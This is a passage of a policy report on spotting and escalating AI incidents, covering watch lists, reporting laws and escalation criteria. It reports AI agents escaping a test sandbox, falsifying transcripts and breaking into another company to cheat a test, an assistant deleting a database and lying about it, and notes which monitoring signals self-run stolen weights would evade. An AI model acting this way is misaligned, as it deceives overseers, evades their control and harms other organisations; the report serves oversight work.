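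**Staff time.** Patton's colleagues gave up some useful methods of tracking signs because the methods took too much time and staff. Software has made collection much less work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected and scored more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X. Their method identified 319 incidents in the last month of the study. Checking each one for an hour would occupy two full-time analysts. Company logs require a different kind of work, because the team has to negotiate access and protect whatever it receives.

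**Faking and hiding.** Ramsey and Boerner suggested grouping indicators by how easily the Soviet bloc could manipulate them. Their judges associated a sudden softening of Soviet propaganda with general war, perhaps because the softening might be meant to make the United States relax. An AI system's own account of its reasoning is about as easy to manipulate as propaganda, and OpenAI's agents had already worked out how to falsify their transcripts. Bollinger and colleagues give little weight to activity at an inhuman pace or without breaks, because anyone can imitate it. People can also easily doctor a screenshot of a rebellious chatbot. A public link to the conversation on the company's own site is much harder to fake, though a user may still have coaxed the chatbot into misbehaving.

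The use of computing power is harder to hide. Bollinger and colleagues argue that a highly capable agent has to send each step of its reasoning to one of the few cloud providers that run the strongest models. They consider this traffic the most reliable place to look at present. Monitoring it would reveal an agent that depends on a commercial model, but would miss a model that had stolen its own weights and was running them on its own machine. Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders have less to observe when an agent runs locally.

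### A sample watch list

No indicator does well on all five tests, so a practical list has to combine indicators with different strengths. The loss-of-control list below follows the steps of an escape and adds a few slower signs. It is a sample, and nobody has tried it.

| What to look for | Data source | Likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate runs exchange messages or files | Developers' storage logs; public wikis and code repositories | The task calls for teamwork |
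| An agent uses credentials nobody gave it | Access logs at the developer and at the company that issued them | An authorised hacking test |
| A transfer large enough to hold a model's weights goes to an unknown address | Network logs at the developer and its cloud provider | A backup |
| A server keeps calling a commercial model, and no customer will answer for it | Traffic and billing records at cloud and model providers | A forgotten business program |
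| A run continues after someone orders it to stop | Operations logs at developers and their customers | An ordinary software fault |
| Reports of agents deceiving users suddenly increase | Transcripts that users post in public | More users, or one post that spread widely |
| Agents gain authority over a critical system | Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | A supervised trial |

In an AI-assisted attack, by contrast, the attacker needs a capable model that will cooperate, a target, and a way in. There will usually be a victim who can report something.

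| What to look for | Data source | Likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new model completes simulated attacks that earlier ones could not | Published results from model evaluators | The model had seen the test in training |
| Accounts on an AI service work through the stages of a break-in | The developer's misuse team | Paid security testing |
| Working credentials appear in public | Scans of public code repositories | The owner has already cancelled them |
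| Weak probes at several companies share a pattern | Security alerts that the companies agree to pool | Routine criminal scanning |
| An intruder uses great skill on a trivial target | Reports from incident responders | The target matters for a reason the team doesn't know |

The last item comes from Bollinger and colleagues, whose interviewees thought a mismatch between skill and purpose was among the most useful signs. This mismatch also fits the July attack, whose purpose was to cheat on a test.

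The innocent explanations are included because they determine how likely a signal is when nothing is wrong, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Whoever is on duty can also check them first. For example, one call to the developer can confirm whether a large transfer was a scheduled backup.

Companies hold most of the data behind both lists. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a LessWrong proposal, suggests monitoring how AI developers and their customers use the models, in ways that protect the privacy of both. That would cover places like OpenAI's test environment, where nearly all the early signs appeared in 2026. A team limited to public sources could use the transcripts, wikis, code repositories, official filings and test results, but would have little chance of seeing an escape in progress.

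Several of the loss-of-control signs appeared at OpenAI, starting with the agents' notes to one another in May. This is weak evidence that the list works, because the list draws on those events. A fairer test would be to freeze the list now and score it against future incidents.

### What if the signs are already everywhere?

If Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are right that all seven of their indicators have already occurred, another occurrence may be only weak evidence of an emergency. A behaviour that appears every month in ordinary life is almost as likely to appear without an emergency as during one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and seeing it again barely changes the odds.

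Evidence from public transcripts supports this objection. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, and none was catastrophic. If those incidents were a fair sample, the chance that any such incident is part of a catastrophe would be below about 0.4%, by a standard statistical bound. The sample isn't quite fair, since it includes only what users noticed and chose to post, and newer models may behave differently. Still, these behaviours alone are a poor reason to wake anyone up.

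The team can learn more from a change in the rate of incidents. In the same study, the monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. If incidents occurred independently at a steady average of 65 a month, the count would usually vary by only about 8 in either direction, so chance doesn't explain the rise. Growing interest in the subject doesn't fully explain it either, because posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold. But the number of agents in use may have grown faster than the number of posts about them. To rule out that explanation, the team would need the number of incidents per million agent sessions, and only the developers can supply the session counts.

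A real rise over six months could justify raising the team's starting odds of an emergency, but it wouldn't show that one was beginning tonight. If those odds doubled to 2 in 1,000, the signal with a ratio of 20 would imply a probability of nearly 4%. A sudden jump within a day would be a better reason to call someone.

Combinations can also help, but the seven indicators overlap too much for a simple count to be meaningful. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify the deleted database as deception, self-preservation and scheming, mostly because the assistant lied about a mistake. Three indicators in a single case is one sign of their second-highest warning level, yet they describe this case as an isolated event that people quickly contained.

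A combination of signs is more informative when the signs come from separate actions and different records. Patton's colleagues looked for such combinations on a long roll of shelf paper, where they entered each sign by the date it happened, regardless of when the report arrived. On such a roll, the unauthorised internet access that a team at OpenAI saw in late May would have appeared just before the two alerts that followed.

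## What must AI developers report, to whom and how fast?

Only OpenAI could have filled in that roll at the time, because the signs from May and June existed almost entirely in its own records. Gomez and colleagues call this problem detection asymmetry. They find that for most kinds of AI incident, the early signs are visible almost entirely inside the developers, who also have the least institutional incentive to report them. But a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn whether anyone was harmed, while the police who find the victims don't know that a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues take this as an argument for compulsory reporting. Their evidence is ten cases that they selected, but the July attack fits the pattern well.

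Most of what a developer must report under the laws of California, New York and the EU is harm that has already happened.

### What counts as an incident

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
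- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

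Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign power stole a model's weights, as in one of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, the theft alone would not require the developer to report anything to California.

Whether SB 53 covered the July attack also depends on the law's deception category, which excludes tests of whether a model will deceive its developer. ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exclusion does not apply to it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not cover the attack because it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. A state lawyer could argue that agents that faked transcripts had deceived OpenAI outside any test of deception, but would also have to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told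 KQED that he still thought it was strong. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was calling the gap a mistake.

New York's RAISE Act will use the same four categories when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature rewrote it early in 2026 to align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law.

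The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Gomez and colleagues find that this definition too requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for rights. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet the reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

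The code's duties also start earlier than those in the state laws. Signatories have to track warning signs before anything serious happens, because such information is often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost" by the time a company recognises an incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI may have had a similar problem, since its leaders didn't know in early July what their own responders had found in June.

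### Who receives the report, and when

A Californian report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. It needs only the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public can't obtain it through a records request. The agency may pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing trade secrets and security. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which may share them with other government bodies. Those reports will also be exempt from records requests. European reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets and other sensitive material confidential.

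A watch-and-response team inside one of these governments could therefore arrange to receive copies. An independent team has no right to them.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York will give them 72 hours from when they decide that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder to delay a report by putting off the decision. In both states, if a developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

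Under the European code, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The law firm BCLP says the first report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The breach category fits the July attack better than anything in the state laws, but most of the attackers ran on an unreleased prototype, and it isn't clear that the European duty covers unreleased models. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

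The table compares these limits with the 58-hour attack on Hugging Face. The last two columns give the date a report would have been due if the rule had been in force and had covered events at OpenAI, counting from the alert of 27 June or the alert of 19 July.

| Rule | Time allowed | Multiple of the 58-hour attack | Due, counting from 27 June | Due, counting from 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, ordinary report | 15 days | 6.2 | 12 July | 3 August |
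| New York, ordinary report | 72 hours | 1.2 | 30 June | 22 July |
| Both states, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 0.4 | 28 June | 20 July |
| EU code, longest limit | 15 days | 6.2 | 12 July | 3 August |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 2.1 | 2 July | 24 July |
| EU code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 0.8 | 29 June | 21 July |
| Proposed national security regime | 24 hours | 0.4 | 28 June | 20 July |

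In a case that builds up slowly, the event that starts the reporting clock matters more than the length of the deadline. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. If the clock had started on 27 June, a deadline of five days or less would have given officials at least nine days to act before the break-in, while a 15-day deadline would have expired in the middle of the attack. If it had started on 19 July, even a 24-hour report would have come a week after the attack ended.

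In a fast case, 24 hours may be too long to wait for a report. In the earlier invented example, the engineer noticed the escaped model's traffic at hour 14. A report 24 hours later would arrive at hour 38, two hours after containment had become impossible.

### Starting the clock before the harm

The last row of the table comes from *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a proposal by Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. The developer would support each broad claim, such as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat", with narrower claims, each backed by evidence. For example, the developer might claim that the model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training attack the power grid,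 and cite an experiment in which such people did no better with the model than without it.

An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. For example, a developer that finds its model coaching someone through an attack on an electricity substation must report it, even if no power is lost. The developer must report the incident immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it, by calling a phone line staffed at all hours or sending a standard form to a constantly monitored address.

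Ortega argues that this is easier to apply under pressure than the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead" to serious harm, since the developer has done much of the thinking in advance. The proposal also follows older industries in counting near misses. In 2024 an American nuclear operator notified its regulator because a structure that helps contain radiation after a meltdown had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories have 24 hours to report an engineered organism's escape from containment, even if it was never close to making anyone ill. As of April 2026, Gomez and colleagues had found no binding AI rule that required reports of near misses.

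The scheme has gaps, several of which Ortega acknowledges. A developer could file fewer reports by claiming very little, so an agency might have to review each case before release and require some broad claims. Nobody has settled how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI prototype.

But if it had covered internal tests, and OpenAI had claimed that its test agents could not reach the internet, the team that saw agents online in late May would have had to report this within a day, more than six weeks before the break-in. The report might not have helped. OpenAI's own responders knew far more than an official would have learned from a short form, and they let the run continue.

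In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. That describes the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the probing that OpenAI saw on its own network on 27 June.

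Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies in September to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*), but they are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027 (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

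### Alerts by agreement, and whistleblowers

Companies can also warn one another without a law. The Paris Call, a voluntary agreement of November 2026, promises shared alerts about serious incidents.

That promise could be useful if companies keep it. If Hugging Face had alerted every frontier developer on 13 July, OpenAI could have checked its own test runs six days before its monitoring tool prompted it to. Other industries have permanent centres for exchanging such warnings.

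One company's disclosure has sometimes been followed by disclosures from others. OpenAI revealed its part in the attack although no disclosure rule required it to, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. It is hard to know whether they would have if OpenAI had kept quiet.

Employees may know about a problem that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of protected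 employees. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

The list of permitted recipients matters most to a watch-and-response team. An OpenAI responder who had doubts on 27 June could have reported them to the attorney general, though it would have been hard to argue that agents exchanging notes threatened 50 lives. If the responder had called an independent team instead, this part of the law would not have protected the responder. Such a team should tell callers this before they say anything else, and have the attorney general's number ready.

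### The case against faster duties

Some of the resistance is about the burden of complying. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That complaint is fair, but more precise wording can fix the problem, and the amended act kept a 72-hour limit. A developer with customers everywhere will still face several definitions and deadlines. Both states allow for this by letting their agencies accept an equivalent federal rule, but Congress was still deadlocked in August. The European Commission has at least published a standard reporting form, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

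*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, but a reporting duty triggered mostly by injuries will produce little evidence until people have been hurt.

A fast report is also more likely to be wrong. On 19 July OpenAI's responders did not suspect that Hugging Face was involved, so a quick report might have described only a breach of OpenAI's own systems. But an official who had read Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July could have asked whether the two incidents were connected. Both state laws let developers amend a report later, and aviation rules require the first notice of an accident to describe the damage only "so far as is known". A duty to report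 near misses would create a harder problem, because it would bring in many reports of minor events and someone would have to read them all.

Leaks are also a risk. A report on 5 July would have described a software flaw that the vendor might not yet have fixed, which would have been useful to an attacker. Both states therefore keep reports secret and restrict who can see material about models in internal use. But secrecy can also keep information from likely victims. Hugging Face had no more right to see a report about OpenAI's agents than any other member of the public. An agency could reduce this problem by warning likely victims without naming the developer or the flaw.

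Companies probably worry most about legal exposure. A prompt report puts an admission on file before the company's lawyers know what happened, and neither state law promises that it won't be used against the company. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that New York's governor tried to soften the liability, and the amended act leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible. Meanwhile, the penalty for staying silent is fairly small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the developers it applies to, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AI lawmakers could adopt the no-blame principle that aviation uses to investigate near misses, and bar the use of a prompt, honest report as evidence against whoever filed it. That would make it harder to hold companies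 to account, but it seems worthwhile for a team that needs to hear within hours.

### What a team can learn without legal access

Even a team with no right to see the reports can use what these laws make public. Under SB 53, large developers have to publish their safety frameworks, explain any material change within 30 days, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Outsiders can then compare what a company promised with what it did. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026). Developers also announce some dangerous capabilities themselves. In August OpenAI said that a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work (Fortune, 2026). Such documents are useful for slower monitoring, where a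 team decides which companies and models to worry about.

California's first summary of reported incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Both will be anonymous and aggregated. A team can't use them to detect a crisis, but they could provide its first official count of critical incidents, which it needs to estimate base rates. The team could conclude little from a count of zero, because the definition of a critical incident leaves out so much.

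The team can also report incidents itself. Members of the public may file reports with California's emergency office, although the office has to review only those from developers. Companies that sign the European code have to give users and other outsiders a clear channel for reporting incidents, and must monitor the press, research papers and incident databases. A team that finds agents trading messages on an abandoned wiki could send the evidence through these channels and ask developers whose agents they are.

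The team can't treat a company's silence as evidence that nothing has gone wrong. When KQED covered the July attack, it listed Meta among the developers that had disclosed no containment failures, but warned that this didn't mean there had been none. Meta disclosed one within days.

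## When should a signal trigger escalation?

Someone on duty has to decide whether to escalate each signal from a developer's report or the team's own monitoring. Agreeing on a threshold in advance lets the team make part of that decision when nobody is tired or in a hurry.

A threshold can take several forms. A graded scale ranks how bad things have become, as a terrorism threat level does. A fixed list names events that always lead to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. A tolerance sets how far the rate of a persistent harm can rise above normal before the team escalates.

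### A scale from 0 to 5

Alongside their seven indicators of loss of control, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of warning levels, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Nobody has seen any indication of loss of control, even in research |
| 1, low | Indications appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same indicator |
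| 3, high | Incidents in real use form a consistent pattern; two or more indicators occur together; or old anomalies become more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Incidents are widespread; one case shows three or more indicators; there is evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm has occurred; or systems can operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale; or a system pursuing the wrong goals has caused cascading damage |

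The wording is ambiguous when applied to real cases. The coding assistant that deleted a company's database in 2025 showed three indicators, hid what it had done and caused measurable harm, but only at one company. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues separate most of their level 4 conditions with semicolons and don't say whether one is enough. If it is, the deletion was a level 4 event, but if all of those conditions must hold, it was level 3, because two or more indicators occurred together. The July attack is also hard to classify. OpenAI's agents were taking a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they got around their isolation and broke into another company, which sounds like level 4.

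In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma offers a simpler test for the step from level 3 to level 4, which is whether people could, in theory, still reverse the situation. The test is useful to a duty officer, but it doesn't match the written scale. The company could restore its deleted database, so by Verma's test the case stays below level 4 despite the measurable harm.

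Timing is a bigger problem. According to the paper, systems of this kind may already be in use at scale by level 4, and at the most serious levels people may have too little time to contain them. A team that waits for level 4 before calling anyone senior is therefore likely to fail the time condition. It would have to escalate at level 3 or earlier.

But the world may already be at level 3. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies now. The 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from public transcripts look a lot like a consistent pattern across different products, which is one of the conditions for level 3. If that reading is right, a duty officer can't use the scale to tell how the situation has changed since the night before.

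The scale is hard to use partly because it grades two different things, the general state of AI and the seriousness of a single case, and none of its levels is tied to an action. It seems better suited to slower decisions, such as a monthly review of how many people should be on call, than to deciding whether to call someone tonight.

### Eight criteria, including a list that always escalates

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the full version of the escalation test mentioned earlier. Its eight criteria, chosen from 27 candidates, form a flowchart with three possible results: escalate (mobilising an international response), alert (sharing information or offering support) or discard. A discarded incident may still need attention from its developer or a national authority.

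| Criterion | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Continue, noting how confident the answer is | Discard, unless confidence is low |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Has an event on the fixed list occurred? | Escalate immediately | Continue |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess the related incidents together | Assess it alone |
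| 5a | Has harm occurred in a recognised category? | Go to 5b | Go to 6 |
| 5b | Is the harm severe or catastrophic (4 or 5 on a five-point scale)? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6 | Does the incident's spread across borders call for coordination? | Escalate, or alert if a warning is enough | Continue |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert | Discard |

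Criterion 3, the fixed list, has three entries, and a signal can meet any of them before anyone has been hurt. The first is expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is the theft of a model's weights, if the model could add significantly to misuse and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained. The third is a developer being unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents.

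The criteria leave out intent because investigators can rarely establish it early on. This omission would have helped in July, when Hugging Face could see an attack but not who or what was behind it.

For criterion 7, Gomez and colleagues suggest scoring irreversibility from 0 (all the damage can be undone) to 1 (none of it can). The team would start with the worst score that the first report allows, then revise it as evidence arrives. If a developer reports that someone has copied a dangerous model's weights and that it doesn't know where they went, the provisional score is 1. This follows an argument from environmental economics that it is worth keeping options open until more is known when damage may be permanent and its extent is uncertain. The approach works only if the team scores only outcomes that the evidence supports. People can imagine almost any agent with internet access starting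 a catastrophe, so a team that scored imagined outcomes would escalate almost everything.

### One incident, step by step

The surge of sexual images from Grok in January 2026 passes through most of the chart. In the detailed results, Gomez and colleagues assess it like this:

1. Grok made the images, so AI was a cause, with high confidence.
2. The system is in scope.
3. Nothing on the fixed list has occurred.
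4. Thousands of users, acting separately, produced the same kind of harm with the same tool. The images therefore count as one cluster.
5. The harm falls into several categories, including privacy and toxic content. Even taken together, though, it scores only 3 out of 5 for severity, one point short of escalation.
6. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions have opened investigations, which confirms harm in more than one country. The incident escalates.

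Criterion 7 would have supported the same result, since nobody can recall images that have spread online.

The severity score of 3 looks too low. Nearly 10% of the content that the research group AI Forensics recovered showed minors in sexual activities, but the scale cannot give extra weight to harm to children. It is built around tangible losses and barely covers distress or lost dignity.

Criterion 6, the one that did work, may have worked slowly. Regulators open investigations after harm has spread, so a duty officer would have had much less evidence for it on the first evening. A count of images per hour could have prompted a call sooner.

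### Ten incidents, and what the test can't tell

Gomez and colleagues walked ten incidents through the chart. Five escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded.

| Incident | Result | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate | 5b |
| Sexual images from Grok | Escalate | 6 |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | 6 |
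| Russian influence campaign using AI-made news | Escalate | 5b |
| Russian effort to seed AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | 5b |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | 8 |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work | Alert | 8 |
| Alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed link to AI | Discard | 1 |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | 2 |
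| OpenAI's failure to alert police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | 1 |

The espionage case did not meet any criterion on the fixed list, because Anthropic kept control of its model throughout and disrupted the campaign. It escalated because the attackers had compromised critical infrastructure in several countries.

The Moltbook case is the best argument for a near-miss criterion. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million authentication tokens, the keys that let software act for an account. Moltbook secured the database within hours, so little harm resulted. A criminal with the same access could have caused harm at level 4 or 5, and other agent platforms may well have the same weakness.

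The results depend heavily on judgement, and the paper isn't always consistent. It scores the Grok cluster at 3 in the detailed results but at 4 to 5 in the discussion. It also says no domain is out of scope, then discards the military case as out of scope, even though that case had the highest estimated severity of the ten. Under the stated rule, the military case would have been escalated, for a total of six escalations and two discards.

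The method has other limits. The people who wrote the criteria also chose the cases and applied the test, without time pressure and mostly knowing how each case had turned out. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers, and they recommend tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. They also selected for serious risks and difficult edge cases, so the test doesn't show how often the chart would lead a team to escalate trivial incidents. A team would have to learn that from a few months of ordinary reports.

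The July attack is a useful extra case because it came after the criteria were written. On 27 June, a team following the chart would probably have discarded the signal. OpenAI could still stop the run, nobody had been harmed, and the responders had no reason to think they had narrowly avoided a disaster. By 16 July, Hugging Face had announced an attack by an AI system whose developer nobody could name. Read literally, criterion 3 was met, because no developer had confirmed that it could stop the system. But in the case of the coding agent, whose operator and model were also unknown, Gomez and colleagues decided that the developer could still intervene and moved on to the next criterion. A team using this list would need to decide beforehand to treat an unknown developer as one that hasn't confirmed control.

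### Four faults in existing rules

When they compared their criteria with existing rules, Gomez and colleagues found four design faults that lead people to miss or misjudge incidents.

Most reporting duties in California and the EU are triggered by harm, which the developer may never see. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm is confirmed if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. Gomez and Machado (2026) also warn, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that the chance to prevent harm may have gone by the time anyone confirms it.

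The Canadian shooting illustrates the fault and also a gap in the proposed remedy. OpenAI had closed the user's account for violent activity but did not alert the police, because its internal threshold required a credible and imminent risk. The eight criteria would not have led to an alert either, because the case drops out at the first step: AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. A watch-and-response team should probably pass such a warning straight to the police, whether or not it counts as an AI incident.

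If incidents are judged one at a time, a single Grok image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, even if there are thousands of others. Criterion 4 therefore groups incidents that share a cause and occur close enough together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or software component. It is 60 days for a similar setting or group of users, and 90 days when different models develop the same behaviour.

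These windows can close too early. Investigators took months or years to connect the parts of the Russian campaign, and the chart has no way to reopen an old case. In a smaller case, some of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May, 32 days before the first alert, so a strict 30-day window would have kept the two events apart. A single developer also can't see most patterns that involve its competitors. Gomez and colleagues conclude that only a central body with data from several companies could find them, and a watch-and-response team could be that body.

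**Some legal wording can't be tested quickly.** One category of serious incident in the EU's AI Act is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A court can decide whether that has happened, but a duty officer can't do so quickly. Gomez and colleagues recommend choosing measurable substitutes in advance and trying them on real cases. Their own fixed list needs this too, because people could argue for days about whether a stolen model adds "significantly" to misuse. A team could avoid that argument by listing the models whose theft always counts.

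The chart itself makes the mistake of treating continuing harm as a single event. Chatbots are available almost everywhere, so once somebody notices that they are causing psychological harm, the harm meets criterion 6 every day from then on.

### A tolerance for harm that continues

Some fraud happens every day, so banks compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI in three steps: agree on what to count, measure it continuously, then decide how large a change should trigger escalation.

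OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, show serious mental health risk factors can serve as the baseline in an example. The other numbers here are invented, because OpenAI's figure is a snapshot and doesn't indicate how much the rate normally varies. Suppose that OpenAI measures it every week for three months and finds a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 0.002 percentage points. The team might then escalate if either of these happens:

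- The rate exceeds 0.076% in any week (three standard deviations above the baseline).
- The rate exceeds 0.073% for three weeks in a row (one and a half standard deviations above it).

If the next five readings are 0.071%, 0.069%, 0.074%, 0.075% and 0.075%, no single reading is high enough to trigger escalation, but the fifth is the third in a row above 0.073%, so the team escalates. By then about 36,000 more people than usual are showing risk factors each week.

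If the readings were independent and followed a bell curve, chance alone would set off the one-week trigger about once in 14 years and the three-week trigger about once in 70 years. Real readings would fit these assumptions less well, because a holiday, a news event or a change to the software that classifies conversations could move the rate for weeks. The team should therefore first ask whether OpenAI has changed how it counts.

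The baseline also has to stay fixed until someone decides to change it. Suppose the rate rises by 1% a month. After a year it would be about 13% higher, adding some 63,000 people a week. If the team recalculated its baseline every month, it might never notice, because each small rise would become part of the next baseline. With a fixed baseline, the three-week trigger would probably go off within about five months.

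A baseline describes what is usual, which may be far from acceptable, and each developer in effect chooses its own baseline. Anthropic's researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality. They found severe potential for it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. OpenAI counts users with certain risk factors, while Anthropic counts conversations, so nobody can tell from these figures which company's users are worse off.

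The Grok images had to be counted hourly because weekly measurements would have been far too slow. A tolerance is also useless when even the first event is unacceptable, as with the theft of a model's weights.

### What European finance already does

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks in the financial sector, is a precedent for testable thresholds. The detailed thresholds are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which is in force. As Gomez and colleagues summarise them, they include more than 100,000 affected clients or 10% of users, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a financial impact above €100,000.

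*Incident classification*, an online guide to the rules, explains how these combine. An incident is major if it affects critical services and either meets at least two of the thresholds or involves a malicious break-in that may lead to data loss. For example, if a critical payment service fails for 30 hours and 120,000 clients can't use it, the incident is major, and nobody has to judge how serious it feels. Firms also have to add up incidents with the same cause over six months, twice the longest window that Gomez and colleagues propose.

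Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), as reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, a firm that takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident as major must send its first notification within four hours of classifying it. Because the four hours start at classification, a slow decision delays the notification. An AI team would do better to start counting when someone first sees the evidence.

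DORA's numbers mostly measure disruption to a known service, and AI has few equivalents so far. A count of affected clients wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when no clients were affected. The parts of DORA worth borrowing are its use of numbers where they exist, its option of combining two weaker conditions, and its short deadline.

### A sample rule

The rule below combines a fixed list with a tolerance and reserves the graded scale for planning. The deadlines are untested suggestions. "Duty official" means whoever is on call for the government the team works with.

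**The clock starts when anyone on the team first sees the evidence. If a case fits more than one row, use the highest.**

| Evidence | Who must be told | Time allowed | If no one answers |
|---|---|---|---|
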